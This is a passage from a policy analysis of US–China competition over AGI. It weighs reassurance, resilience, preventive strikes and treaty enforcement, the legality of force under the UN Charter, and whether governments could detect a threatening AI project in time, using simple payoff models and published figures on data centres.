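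They add that breaking the promise would always have a downside, since a country that could outgrow its adversaries might prefer that to ruling them as a tyrant. They do not think this is enough to reassure anyone by itself. Their replies make restraint plausible when rivals are unsure, but leave the objection mostly unanswered for the late stage of a fast race, when rivals would have the fewest doubts and the least time.

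### Riding out the race

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy relies less on what rivals believe about American intentions. In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack can still retaliate afterward, so its commanders don't have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller, inspired by the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, want the United States to make its AI infrastructure more resilient and to prepare countermeasures against an adversary's rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons.

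The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster whatever path the technology takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI. It is not a plan to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. Under this strategy, if a rival reached AGI first, the United States would be harder to dominate and would have less reason to launch a desperate attack beforehand. If the United States were ahead, a rival would find American projects harder to stop.

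Some of this spending would be worthwhile even if nobody attacked. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries compete over the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles those problems well has an advantage. Another RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", also favors spending now to keep options open. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 473* that this strategy includes crisis plans and technology for verifying possible agreements.

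However, resilience can make racing more attractive. In the example based on Katzke and Futerman's argument, protection that cut the chance of a successful attack from 60 to 30 percent would again make racing alone worth more than joint restraint. Frelinger and Mueller can accept this because they are not trying to slow AI down, but anyone who thinks that racing will end in a loss of control cannot accept it.

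Rivals might also misread the preparations. Hendrycks and Khoja would see belligerent intent in a state that hardened its projects while refusing openness and negotiation. Countermeasures could raise the same suspicion that missile defense did in the Cold War. An American rideout strategy also would not protect China from American AI, so it would lower China's fear of being dominated only if China built similar defenses.

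### What a rival has to take on trust

The measures differ in how much they depend on American good faith:

| Measure | What the rival still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Promises, diplomacy and appointments | The word of American leaders and their successors |
| Laws and oversight by Congress | That American institutions will hold when the temptation is greatest |
| Model specifications | That nobody has altered the models or built others in secret |
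| Limits built into chips | The chips' design, and the absence of hidden data centers |
| Escrow | That the third party will act and the deposit is large enough |
| Active shields and automatic degradation | The sensors, and the absence of other weapons |
| Resilient data centers | Nothing, because the protection works whatever the rival believes |
| Countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons | Nothing for the defenses to work, but a good deal if they are not to look threatening |

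Inspection can replace some trust in a leader's intentions with evidence about its equipment. But most of the technical measures depend on showing that something, such as a secret model, does not exist, and inspection cannot easily do this.

Reassurance would also have to overcome official US statements about AI and military power. *AI and Grand Strategy*, an argument for restraint published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes the US National Security Strategy's claim that AI "will decide the future of military power". Quaranto, in *Rethinking the AI Arms Race*, quotes Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announcing a plan to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". A Chinese official who reads such statements has grounds to assign *h* a high value, and will need more than a diplomat's word to lower it.

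## The view that governments should keep force ready as a last resort

Reassurance can fail, and protecting a state's own data centers does not stop a rival's project. Some writers therefore want governments to work out in advance when they would use force against an AI project. CNAS has examined denial, in which a state attacks to keep a rival from getting AGI while continuing its own project. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that provides for enforcement, in which a state attacks to uphold a ban that it also obeys, as in Yudkowsky's proposal.

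### What CNAS recommended

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official in the Obama administration and now works at CNAS, published *Superpowers and AGI*. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting whether it will arrive. He examines the choices open to Washington and Beijing in four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is close to having it, only one has it, and both have it.

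Two of the report's nine recommendations concern action against a Chinese project. The report recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The other seven recommendations include a diplomatic channel with China and better tracking of the inputs to AGI, and none of the nine calls for bombing.

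The discussion behind these recommendations covers diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and military strikes. Because the United States leads by some months, Stokes has in mind a surprise breakthrough that brings China close to AGI or gets it there first.

Stokes thinks China's own alleged record of taking American technology would justify theft "legally and normatively". The obstacle is practical, because for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to collect technological secrets.

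Wilkins (2026) notes in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the report's discussion of sabotage describes what any "laggard state" might do. Such a state could send in agents or mount a cyberattack, and a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". China is currently the laggard, so the passage describes Chinese options against American labs at least as well as it describes American options.

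The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama* quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. Conventional munitions can destroy a data center, but planners would have to choose targets and weapons and weigh the risk of general war. Bombing would also cross a threshold that the two countries have never crossed. Stokes nevertheless includes preventive strikes, made before China has AGI, among the measures to consider.

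These options conflict, since a bomb may destroy the model that spies hope to steal. A strike after China has finished its AGI may also come too late, because copies of the weights could survive elsewhere. The military case for striking is therefore strongest when China is about to finish its AGI, which is also when American analysts would know least about what they were destroying. The report acknowledges that its phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or its arrival is hard to observe.

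According to the report, AGI may not automatically bring dominance, because a state might fail to turn it into wealth and military power. This is also a reason not to strike. In the earlier example of a state with no chance of winning the race, attacking made sense only if *b* × *h* exceeded 0.42. A government that saw only a 40 percent chance of AGI making China dominant would therefore not attack, even if it was certain of the worst about China's intentions, because *b* × *h* would be only 0.40.

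### The launch event and the headlines

At an online event on September 3, a week after publication, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This goes somewhat further than a scenario exercise, which tests a decision on paper, because a list of intelligence requirements can send real spies and satellites looking for targets. Stokes compared the task to how an earlier generation learned about nuclear weapons and worked back from the science to the policy. Wilkins prints that remark as though it continued a passage of the report.

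The headlines lost more of the distinction. An AI-written summary on a monitoring site, the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, turned a call for planning into a proposal to attack. The site classed the matter as an "AI hazard", its term for something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. (It adds that its entries are not the OECD's official views.)

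Some of the criticism applies to the report itself, not just the headlines. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers over how China might or might not use them later. The Chinese news outlet Guancha objected that the report turned a technology nobody has built into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, interviewed Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI research institute under a headline that attributed the talk of attack to American anxiety. The Chinese government may see the matter differently from these outlets and Peng.

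Hartung objects to a strike, and Stokes can reply that an exercise commits nobody to one. The exercise might even show that a strike would fail, which would be better for a president to learn before a crisis. But publishing the idea, like an open threat, could give Beijing a fear it does not yet have. According to the report, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide AI work in China the way it does in Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. The news also broke weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI in Washington.

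CNAS had taken a more detached view in a commentary a few months earlier (CNAS, 2025). It described a debate on AGI ranging from "military preemption" to an American Manhattan Project, and recommended starting from humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

### Force to uphold a ban

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence everywhere, perhaps for decades. They work at the institute that Yudkowsky helped found, and their draft puts his 2023 call for airstrikes into legal terms. They think a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that AI developers are not on track to avoid it.

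The United States and China would lead the coalition and form the first Executive Council, which could later take in other states. Both would obey the same limits as everyone else. The agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips, working at half their rated speed in a low-precision format, would need about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one.

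The upper limit is low enough that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as it allows. People could keep using existing models, but no developer could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because training methods improve each year, getting more out of the same computation.

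They expect most countries to join once the two superpowers have, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. But a halt that left anyone out would not last. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition therefore needs a way to deal with a country that refuses to join.

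Article XII, on "Protective Actions", allows any member state to act without waiting for a vote if it has credible evidence that a government or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is working toward superintelligence or is about to start. The state may then sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military means.

The article sets limits on this power:

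- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort. Except in an emergency, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first.
- The attacker must keep harm to civilians as low as it can.
- It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.
- It must say publicly what it is attacking and why, and what would make it stop. It must stop once the danger has gone.

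Other members, for their part, undertake not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms.

The threat is explicit so that nobody has to carry it out. A government that knows the consequences before it buys the chips has less reason to buy them. If an attack does come, everyone can see from the published terms that it is aimed at one project and is not the start of a wider war. If the text were vaguer, a determined government could hope that the others would only protest.

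Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also say it would give up useful AI and the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. Article XII adds another danger, because the state that judges the evidence may also be the one that wants to attack. Requiring a vote first would guard against abuse, but it could also let a fast project finish before the council decided.

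In *Refining MAIM*, from April 2025, David Abecassis considers how the standoff proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. A threat deters a government only if the government knows which act would trigger the attack, expects rivals to notice the act in time, believes they will respond, and expects to end up worse off than if it had held back. An intelligence recursion makes a poor red line by this standard, because it might advance too fast for rivals to recognize it and react.

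The draft treaty sets its red line much earlier, at a number that an engineer can calculate before a training run begins. Outsiders might not be able to check that number.

### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force against a threat to international peace, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think self-defense also covers an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite a test from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The test requires the need to act to be so immediate that it leaves no time to deliberate.

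Few accept the use of force against a danger that is further off. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

A preventive strike on a Chinese data center would almost certainly be illegal by these rules. Training a model is not an armed attack. To claim that one was imminent, Washington would need evidence that China was about to use AGI against it, not just that China was about to have it. The Security Council could not authorize the strike either, because China has a veto. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could consider building superintelligence an act of war. Governments may come to see it that way, but the Charter would then have to permit force against a harm that nobody has yet inflicted, and any state could make the same argument about a rival's new weapon.

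The milder options are easier to defend under international law. It has no general ban on peacetime spying, so stealing a model needs less justification than Stokes offers. Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack. Corrupting a training run without breaking any equipment might not count as force.

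After Iran's attacks on Amazon, The Intercept (2026) raised the separate legal question of whether a company's servers become lawful targets once the company works closely with armed forces. The laws of war let a state at war hit a civilian building that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, subject to limits on harm to civilians. That rule governs how states fight and does not give them permission to start a war.

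A ban would improve the enforcer's legal position, though less than its drafters might hope. They appeal to the right of self-defense, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone and could arrive too fast for a later response. This argument has the same weakness as the one for a strike on China, and a treaty cannot fix it because the UN Charter overrides obligations under any other agreement. A member that signed Article XII has arguably consented to attack in advance, but lawyers would dispute whether that consent was valid, especially if the government had since withdrawn it. The consent argument does not apply to countries that never signed.

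The Security Council offers a better route. It can act against a threat to the peace without waiting for an armed attack, and in 2004 it ordered all states, whatever treaties they had signed, to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. It could impose the training limits on all states in the same way and authorize force to enforce them. If Washington and Beijing led the agreement, two of the five members with vetoes would already support it. Russia, Britain or France could still veto the resolution, and none of the five would authorize an attack on itself.

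Making the threat explicit also creates a legal problem. The UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as attacks, and the International Court of Justice reasoned in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A published warning to bomb a rival's data centers could therefore break the law even if the government never carried it out.

### What the target can do to avoid attack

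A country facing Article XII can avoid attack by obeying the same rule as its attacker, which means keeping its existing AI and putting its chips under monitoring. Under denial, the only way to avoid attack is to give up a race that its rival will continue. The country may consider that worse than being bombed if it believes that losing would leave it at the rival's mercy.

The payoffs from the start of the report show the difference. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth −200, and a race that nobody wins is worth 0. Suppose an attack has a 60 percent chance of stopping the target's project for good and lowers the target's payoff by a further 50 whether or not it succeeds. If the attack fails, the target wins the race. If it succeeds, the target loses to a rival that is still racing, or nobody wins if a ban is in force.

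| | Target stops | Target continues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker is still racing | −200 | −130 |
| Attacker obeys a ban | 0 | −10 |

The same threat persuades the target to stop under a ban but not under denial. Under denial, the attack would need a better than 83 percent chance of success to deter the target, compared with 50 percent under a ban. At 60 percent, the threat would work under denial only if the harm to the target from losing the race were below 25. If losing did so little harm, the attacker would have little reason to threaten war over it.

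The advantage of a ban depends on the target believing that the enforcer obeys it too. If the target thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that the enforcer is secretly racing and will win, continuing its own project becomes the better choice again. The United States and China would therefore have to open their own facilities to inspection before their threats could do much good. A government keeping force ready for denial could also make its threat more effective by offering to stop its own project if the rival stopped too.

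An enforcer that is bound by its own rule also has a better claim to act for others. An American strike to keep China from getting AGI would protect American power, and other countries could fairly see it as nothing more. A coalition whose own members had given up superintelligence could say it was protecting everyone. Still, a country such as India or Brazil would face limits written largely by two superpowers, and at first would have no seat on the council that judged violations.

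Article XII is hardest to imagine working between the two leaders, the United States and China. To sign it, each government would have to accept in advance that the other might disable one of its data centers, and promise not to retaliate if the attack met the treaty's terms. If either broke the ban, the other would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, just as it would without a treaty.

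## Would a government recognise a threatening project in time?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates as three premises the chain of claims that Wildeford and Delaney had questioned. It gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that, if so, China will attack American AI projects effectively, and a 60 percent chance that, if it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold.

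Delaney uses "disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. An attack counts as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. The 25 percent is therefore an estimate of the chance that threats and attacks will slow AI development by at least that long. It does not cover whether the standoff would last or whether it would be a good thing.

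Delaney describes the premises as largely independent. The multiplication doesn't need them to be, since each figure already assumes that the earlier premises hold. But anyone who changes one figure has to ask whether the others should move too. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The table makes some invented changes to the original figures:

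| Situation | China expects disempowerment | China attacks effectively | US backs down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimate | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| China grows more certain of the danger | 90% | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| It also attacks harder as a result | 90% | 80% | 60% | 43% |
| The US commits itself to retaliation | 70% | 60% | 30% | 13% |
| China believes the commitment | 70% | 40% | 30% | 8% |

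All three figures would have to be about 80 percent for the result to exceed 50 percent. The original figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which could turn a standoff into a war.

Both premises about China depend on it learning of a project in time, because it cannot fear a project it doesn't know about or stop one it discovers too late. In Delaney's account, a very fast advance would take China by surprise, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. MAIM therefore requires an advance that takes months to years.

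### What outsiders can see

Satellites can photograph a large AI project's building site, cooling equipment and power lines. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily detect an undeclared data center. Chip orders also provide evidence, although smuggling makes them less reliable. An analyst can use this information to estimate how much computing power a rival has and how fast that computing power is growing.

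The same signs reveal little about how the rival uses its chips. A new algorithm can double the useful work each chip does without changing the building. From outside, a training run for a better chatbot can look just like one for a system meant to design weapons. A lab can also keep its best model private and use it for AI research, so that no product launch reveals it. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, and outsiders could judge that model's abilities only because the company chose to publish them.

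In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that the case for MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centers. He wants analysts to pay equal attention to algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. His main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which cost much less to develop than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

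The DeepSeek case shows that counting chips can lead analysts to underrate a rival. It is weaker evidence that a country could reach superintelligence on hardware nobody noticed, because DeepSeek narrowed the American lead without ending it.

Arnold also doubts that spies can keep up with AI labs. A lab might make a breakthrough and deploy it before any foreign agency understood what had happened, and the United States alone has at least a dozen frontier labs. He thinks China has the easier task for now, since American labs have lax security and an open society is easier to spy on. American agencies can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but would find it harder to infiltrate the companies themselves. This imbalance partly helps MAIM, because the leading country is also the easier one to watch. The imbalance would do the most harm if China made an unexpected breakthrough.

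Spying is itself a hazard. An agent who reports on a rival's progress may also steal its secrets, and the rival can't tell which the agent was sent to do. It may respond by tightening secrecy or spreading false stories that make its project look weaker than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they count on inspections and the labs' weak security to improve it. Their point about security is the stronger one, because a spy inside a lab can learn what a run is for and how much of the research AI is doing. But labs are under pressure to improve their security. Delaney's list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race includes not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can keep watching.

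### Red lines when progress is gradual

A government with good spies still has to decide which discovery would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a red line because the word is too vague to shape a rival's expectations. They propose intelligence recursion instead, meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than the AI-assisted research that labs already do.

Assisted research can gradually turn into autonomous research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, have sped up its research. In March they completed 23 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October 46 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13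 to 35 percent. Both rates rose by an average of about three percentage points a month. Such gradual change would give a foreign government little indication of when to act.

The averages also hide large differences. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If a lab automated nearly everything but kept a few people to approve the plans, its government could truthfully deny that the research was fully autonomous.

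A foreign analyst has these figures because OpenAI published them, and could not have learned them by observing the company's buildings. OpenAI chooses which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed during the year, so part of the rise may come from better choices of task rather than better models. If a rival threatened to attack once the rate reached some level, a lab could keep the rate down by giving its agents harder work.

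Anthropic uses a different measure, by which its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI, so a foreign government would need espionage to see it.

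A racer that knows its rival is watching for a jump can advance in small steps instead, a tactic Delaney calls salami-slicing. The United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs little by little, so that no single addition seemed worth a war. If each run is 20 percent larger than the last, the runs grow more than tenfold in thirteen steps. If China attacked at any step, it would have to explain why it was attacking now when it had tolerated the step before.

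Delaney points out that a threat can work without a precise line, as do Hendrycks and Khoja. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Delaney thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would respond. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that many laws restrain people by requiring them to be "reasonable", even though the laws don't define the word. A clear line also has a drawback, because a racer can see how far it can safely go.

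But a vague line can lead to attacks that a clear one would prevent. Suppose a lab has ten small steps left, and one of them will trigger an attack. The lab thinks each step is equally likely to be the one. It gains 10 from a step and loses 50 if attacked, so it continues while the risk of the next step is below 20 percent. The first step carries a risk of 10 percent. Each safe step leaves fewer places where the line could be, so the risk rises, reaching 20 percent at the sixth step, and the lab stops after five safe steps.

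The vague line does deter the racer, but there is a 50 percent chance that the rival has already attacked by the time the racer stops. If the rival had announced that it would attack at the sixth step, the racer would have stopped in the same place without an attack. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would do the racer less harm if it crossed the line by mistake. But a mild attack won't stop the racer if the harm it does is smaller than the benefit of taking another step.

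Recursion might also come too late to serve as a red line. Abecassis thinks it could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say months to years. Months would be plenty for a government that has already prepared its attack, but perhaps not for one whose leaders still need convincing. At the tenfold pace of the earlier examples, a three-month-old intelligence report would miss as much progress as normally takes two and a half years.

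If recursion proves too late a red line, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to support earlier red lines with wider margins. The draft treaty's limit on training computation is one such line. Inspectors could measure computation, but a fixed limit goes out of date as algorithms improve. Recursion is much more closely connected to the danger than computation is, but much harder to observe.

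### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

Whether a government recognises a threatening project depends partly on what it is looking for. Xi Jinping stressed in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research center, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contained Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community. Nine days before the speech, Xi had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats this remark as a change of tone.

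In November an article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, gave a stronger warning that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. It also said the abilities of advanced agents are hard to predict with traditional methods of assessment, which is close to Arnold's complaint. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called similar language in the journal earlier that month the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports this judgment but adds that the earlier article did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

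These warnings are about AI itself rather than how the United States might use it. Delaney counts a loss of control as one way in which American superintelligence could disempower China, so the warnings give his first premise some support. They are much weaker evidence that Beijing expects an American government to dominate China. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) describes the concern of Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that AI could be an immediate risk to the party's hold on power.

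Analysts disagree about how seriously Beijing takes AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that this contrast overlooks how the state builds computing centers and funds research while companies turn breakthroughs into products. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 supports either reading, because it calls for exploring "pathways" toward AGI in a passage that also promotes industry-specific models and practical uses.

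jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If officials think the same way, they could watch an American lab automate its research and see mainly a commercial threat. They might then change their minds late and in a hurry. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who was relieved in December 2025 that Beijing did not seem convinced about AGI. He also feared that the longer Beijing took to be convinced, the more the delay would hurt it.

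Diplomacy has so far revealed little more. In September China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Donald Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). After meeting Xi in November, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of the meeting adds few details. Public statements are a poor guide to what Chinese intelligence agencies have concluded.

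### Lessons from nuclear test limits

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have had to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

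A later treaty shows how a numerical limit can produce false alarms. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. During the 1980s the Reagan administration used seismic readings to accuse the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists thought these readings exaggerated the size of Soviet explosions, because the rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test on its territory, and the treaty took effect two years later. The dispute did limited harm, partly because a slightly oversized test could not decide a war.

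An underground nuclear test sends a signal across borders that the state responsible cannot easily suppress. A training run uses power and gives off heat, but so does a data center running a finished model for customers. A government can also wait until after a nuclear test to learn about it, but learning about a rival's superintelligence after it is built would be too late.

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Each country would get some warning, though neither would have to stop at a limit. Declarations would help most with false alarms, because a government could check the explanation for a burst of activity before acting on it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tools that could support this, including cameras that show whether anyone has moved the declared chips,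 and chips that need permission to switch between running models and training them.

Inspection can also reveal weak points that an enemy could exploit in a later crisis. That exposure is part of MAIM's design, but a host that expects an attack will see it as a reason to keep inspectors out. Daley adds that a leader has little incentive to take part if it thinks its advantage could become decisive and lasting. Verification is therefore hardest to obtain when a laggard has the most reason to attack.

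### Missing a real threat, attacking a harmless project

Arnold gives an example of each error. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or they might overlook a powerful new model design and learn of it only after China had built superintelligence.

Better intelligence can reduce both errors. With the intelligence it already has, a government can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that analysts can set their alarm at one of three levels:

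| Alarm | Real bids it catches | Harmless projects it flags | Chance that a flagged project is a real bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Sensitive | 95% | 30% | 26% |

In the earlier example, a state with no chance of winning the race attacked if *b* × *h* exceeded 0.42. That calculation assumed that the rival was making a bid. A government that isn't sure has to multiply by a third number, *s*, the chance that the bid is real. If *b* and *h* are both 80 percent, it attacks only if *s* is above 65 percent. Only the cautious alarm meets that standard, and it misses half of the real bids.

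The racer can make the same calculation. If its rival notices half of all bids, and 60 percent of attacks succeed, the rival will stop only 30 percent of bids. Even if every attack succeeded, the rival would stop only half, because it can't attack bids it doesn't notice. Both figures are well below the roughly 90 percent success rate that a threat of denial needed, in the comparison with nuclear deterrence, to discourage a racer that risked only its investment.

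If covert sabotage were as likely to succeed but left the attacker 10 worse off instead of 50, *s* would only have to exceed 13 percent. The government would then act on the sensitive alarm and respond to 95 percent of real bids, but about three-quarters of its targets would be harmless. A lab that had held back would still face a 30 percent chance of attack, so restraint would protect it less.

Debs and Monteiro's conclusion that states may attack without conclusive evidence therefore applies more readily to sabotage than to missile strikes. Arnold fears a further spiral, in which each side attacks first because it expects the other to attack on suspicion. This argument is less convincing for attacks on AI projects alone, because a rival that loses its data centers can still retaliate with its missiles and most of its hackers. It is more plausible if the first attack also cripples the rival's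 ability to respond.

Researchers could test some of these claims by collecting the satellite images, power records and chip sales data that were available before past models appeared, and asking analysts who had not seen the results to rank the labs. If the analysts misjudged only a few cases like DeepSeek-R1, Arnold's objection would be much weaker. If they were often wrong, MAIM would depend almost entirely on spies. The two governments could also repeat the 1988 experiment with data centers. The host would try to disguise a training run as ordinary service to customers, and the visitors would try to find it.

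The labs' figures will help show how much warning there would be. If AI does nearly all of their research while progress speeds up only gradually, governments will probably have the months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. If progress jumps while people still do much of the work, recursion will have been the wrong warning sign. It is harder to find out how Beijing would interpret such a jump, but one useful sign would be whether Chinese officials start asking, in any talks on joint guardrails, how much research AI is doing inside American labs.

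## Would an attack delay the project for long enough?

A government that recognises a threatening project in time gains little by attacking it if the project is running again a month later. The delay has to last long enough to change who leads the race or to bring the two sides to a deal. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China was about six months behind in early 2025. By that estimate, a Chinese attack that delayed American labs by four months would have left those labs ahead. Retaliation would also have reduced China's gain. If China had delayed the American labs by eight months and retaliation had then delayed China by five, China would have gained only three months.

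Most of the earlier examples assumed that a successful attack ends the race for good. In one of them, a state with a 30 percent chance of winning could carry out a strike that had a 60 percent chance of success. The strike was worth 66 to the state and cost it 50. Suppose instead that a successful strike only delays the rival, and let *v* be the chance that the delay leads to a deal under which nobody wins. Without a deal, the race resumes as before. The strike is then worthwhile only if

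66 × *v* > 50, which means *v* > 0.76.

If the state wants to use the delay to win, the delay has to raise its chance of winning from 30 to about 58 percent. Covert sabotage has to achieve much less to be worthwhile. If it has a 20 percent chance of success and a cost of 5, *v* only has to be above 0.23.

### How much one site represents

In November 2026, the largest known AI data center was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Its estimates for the next two sites are 946 and 824 megawatts. About one in five of these estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the true order may be different.

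Epoch AI compares sites that use different chips by converting their computing power into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. New Carlisle, the largest site, had the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s in March 2026. Another Epoch analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. New Carlisle therefore held about 3.4 percent of that total. Epoch AI estimates the site's capital cost at $35 billion.

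An attack on one site could destroy much of a single lab's computing power while barely reducing the country's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total. A lab of that size would lose two-fifths of its computing power if an attack destroyed a site as large as New Carlisle was in March. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and most AI computing power is probably used for things other than frontier AI. A government that thought its survival was at stake could order those companies to hand over chips. A lab without such help would have to rent them from competitors.

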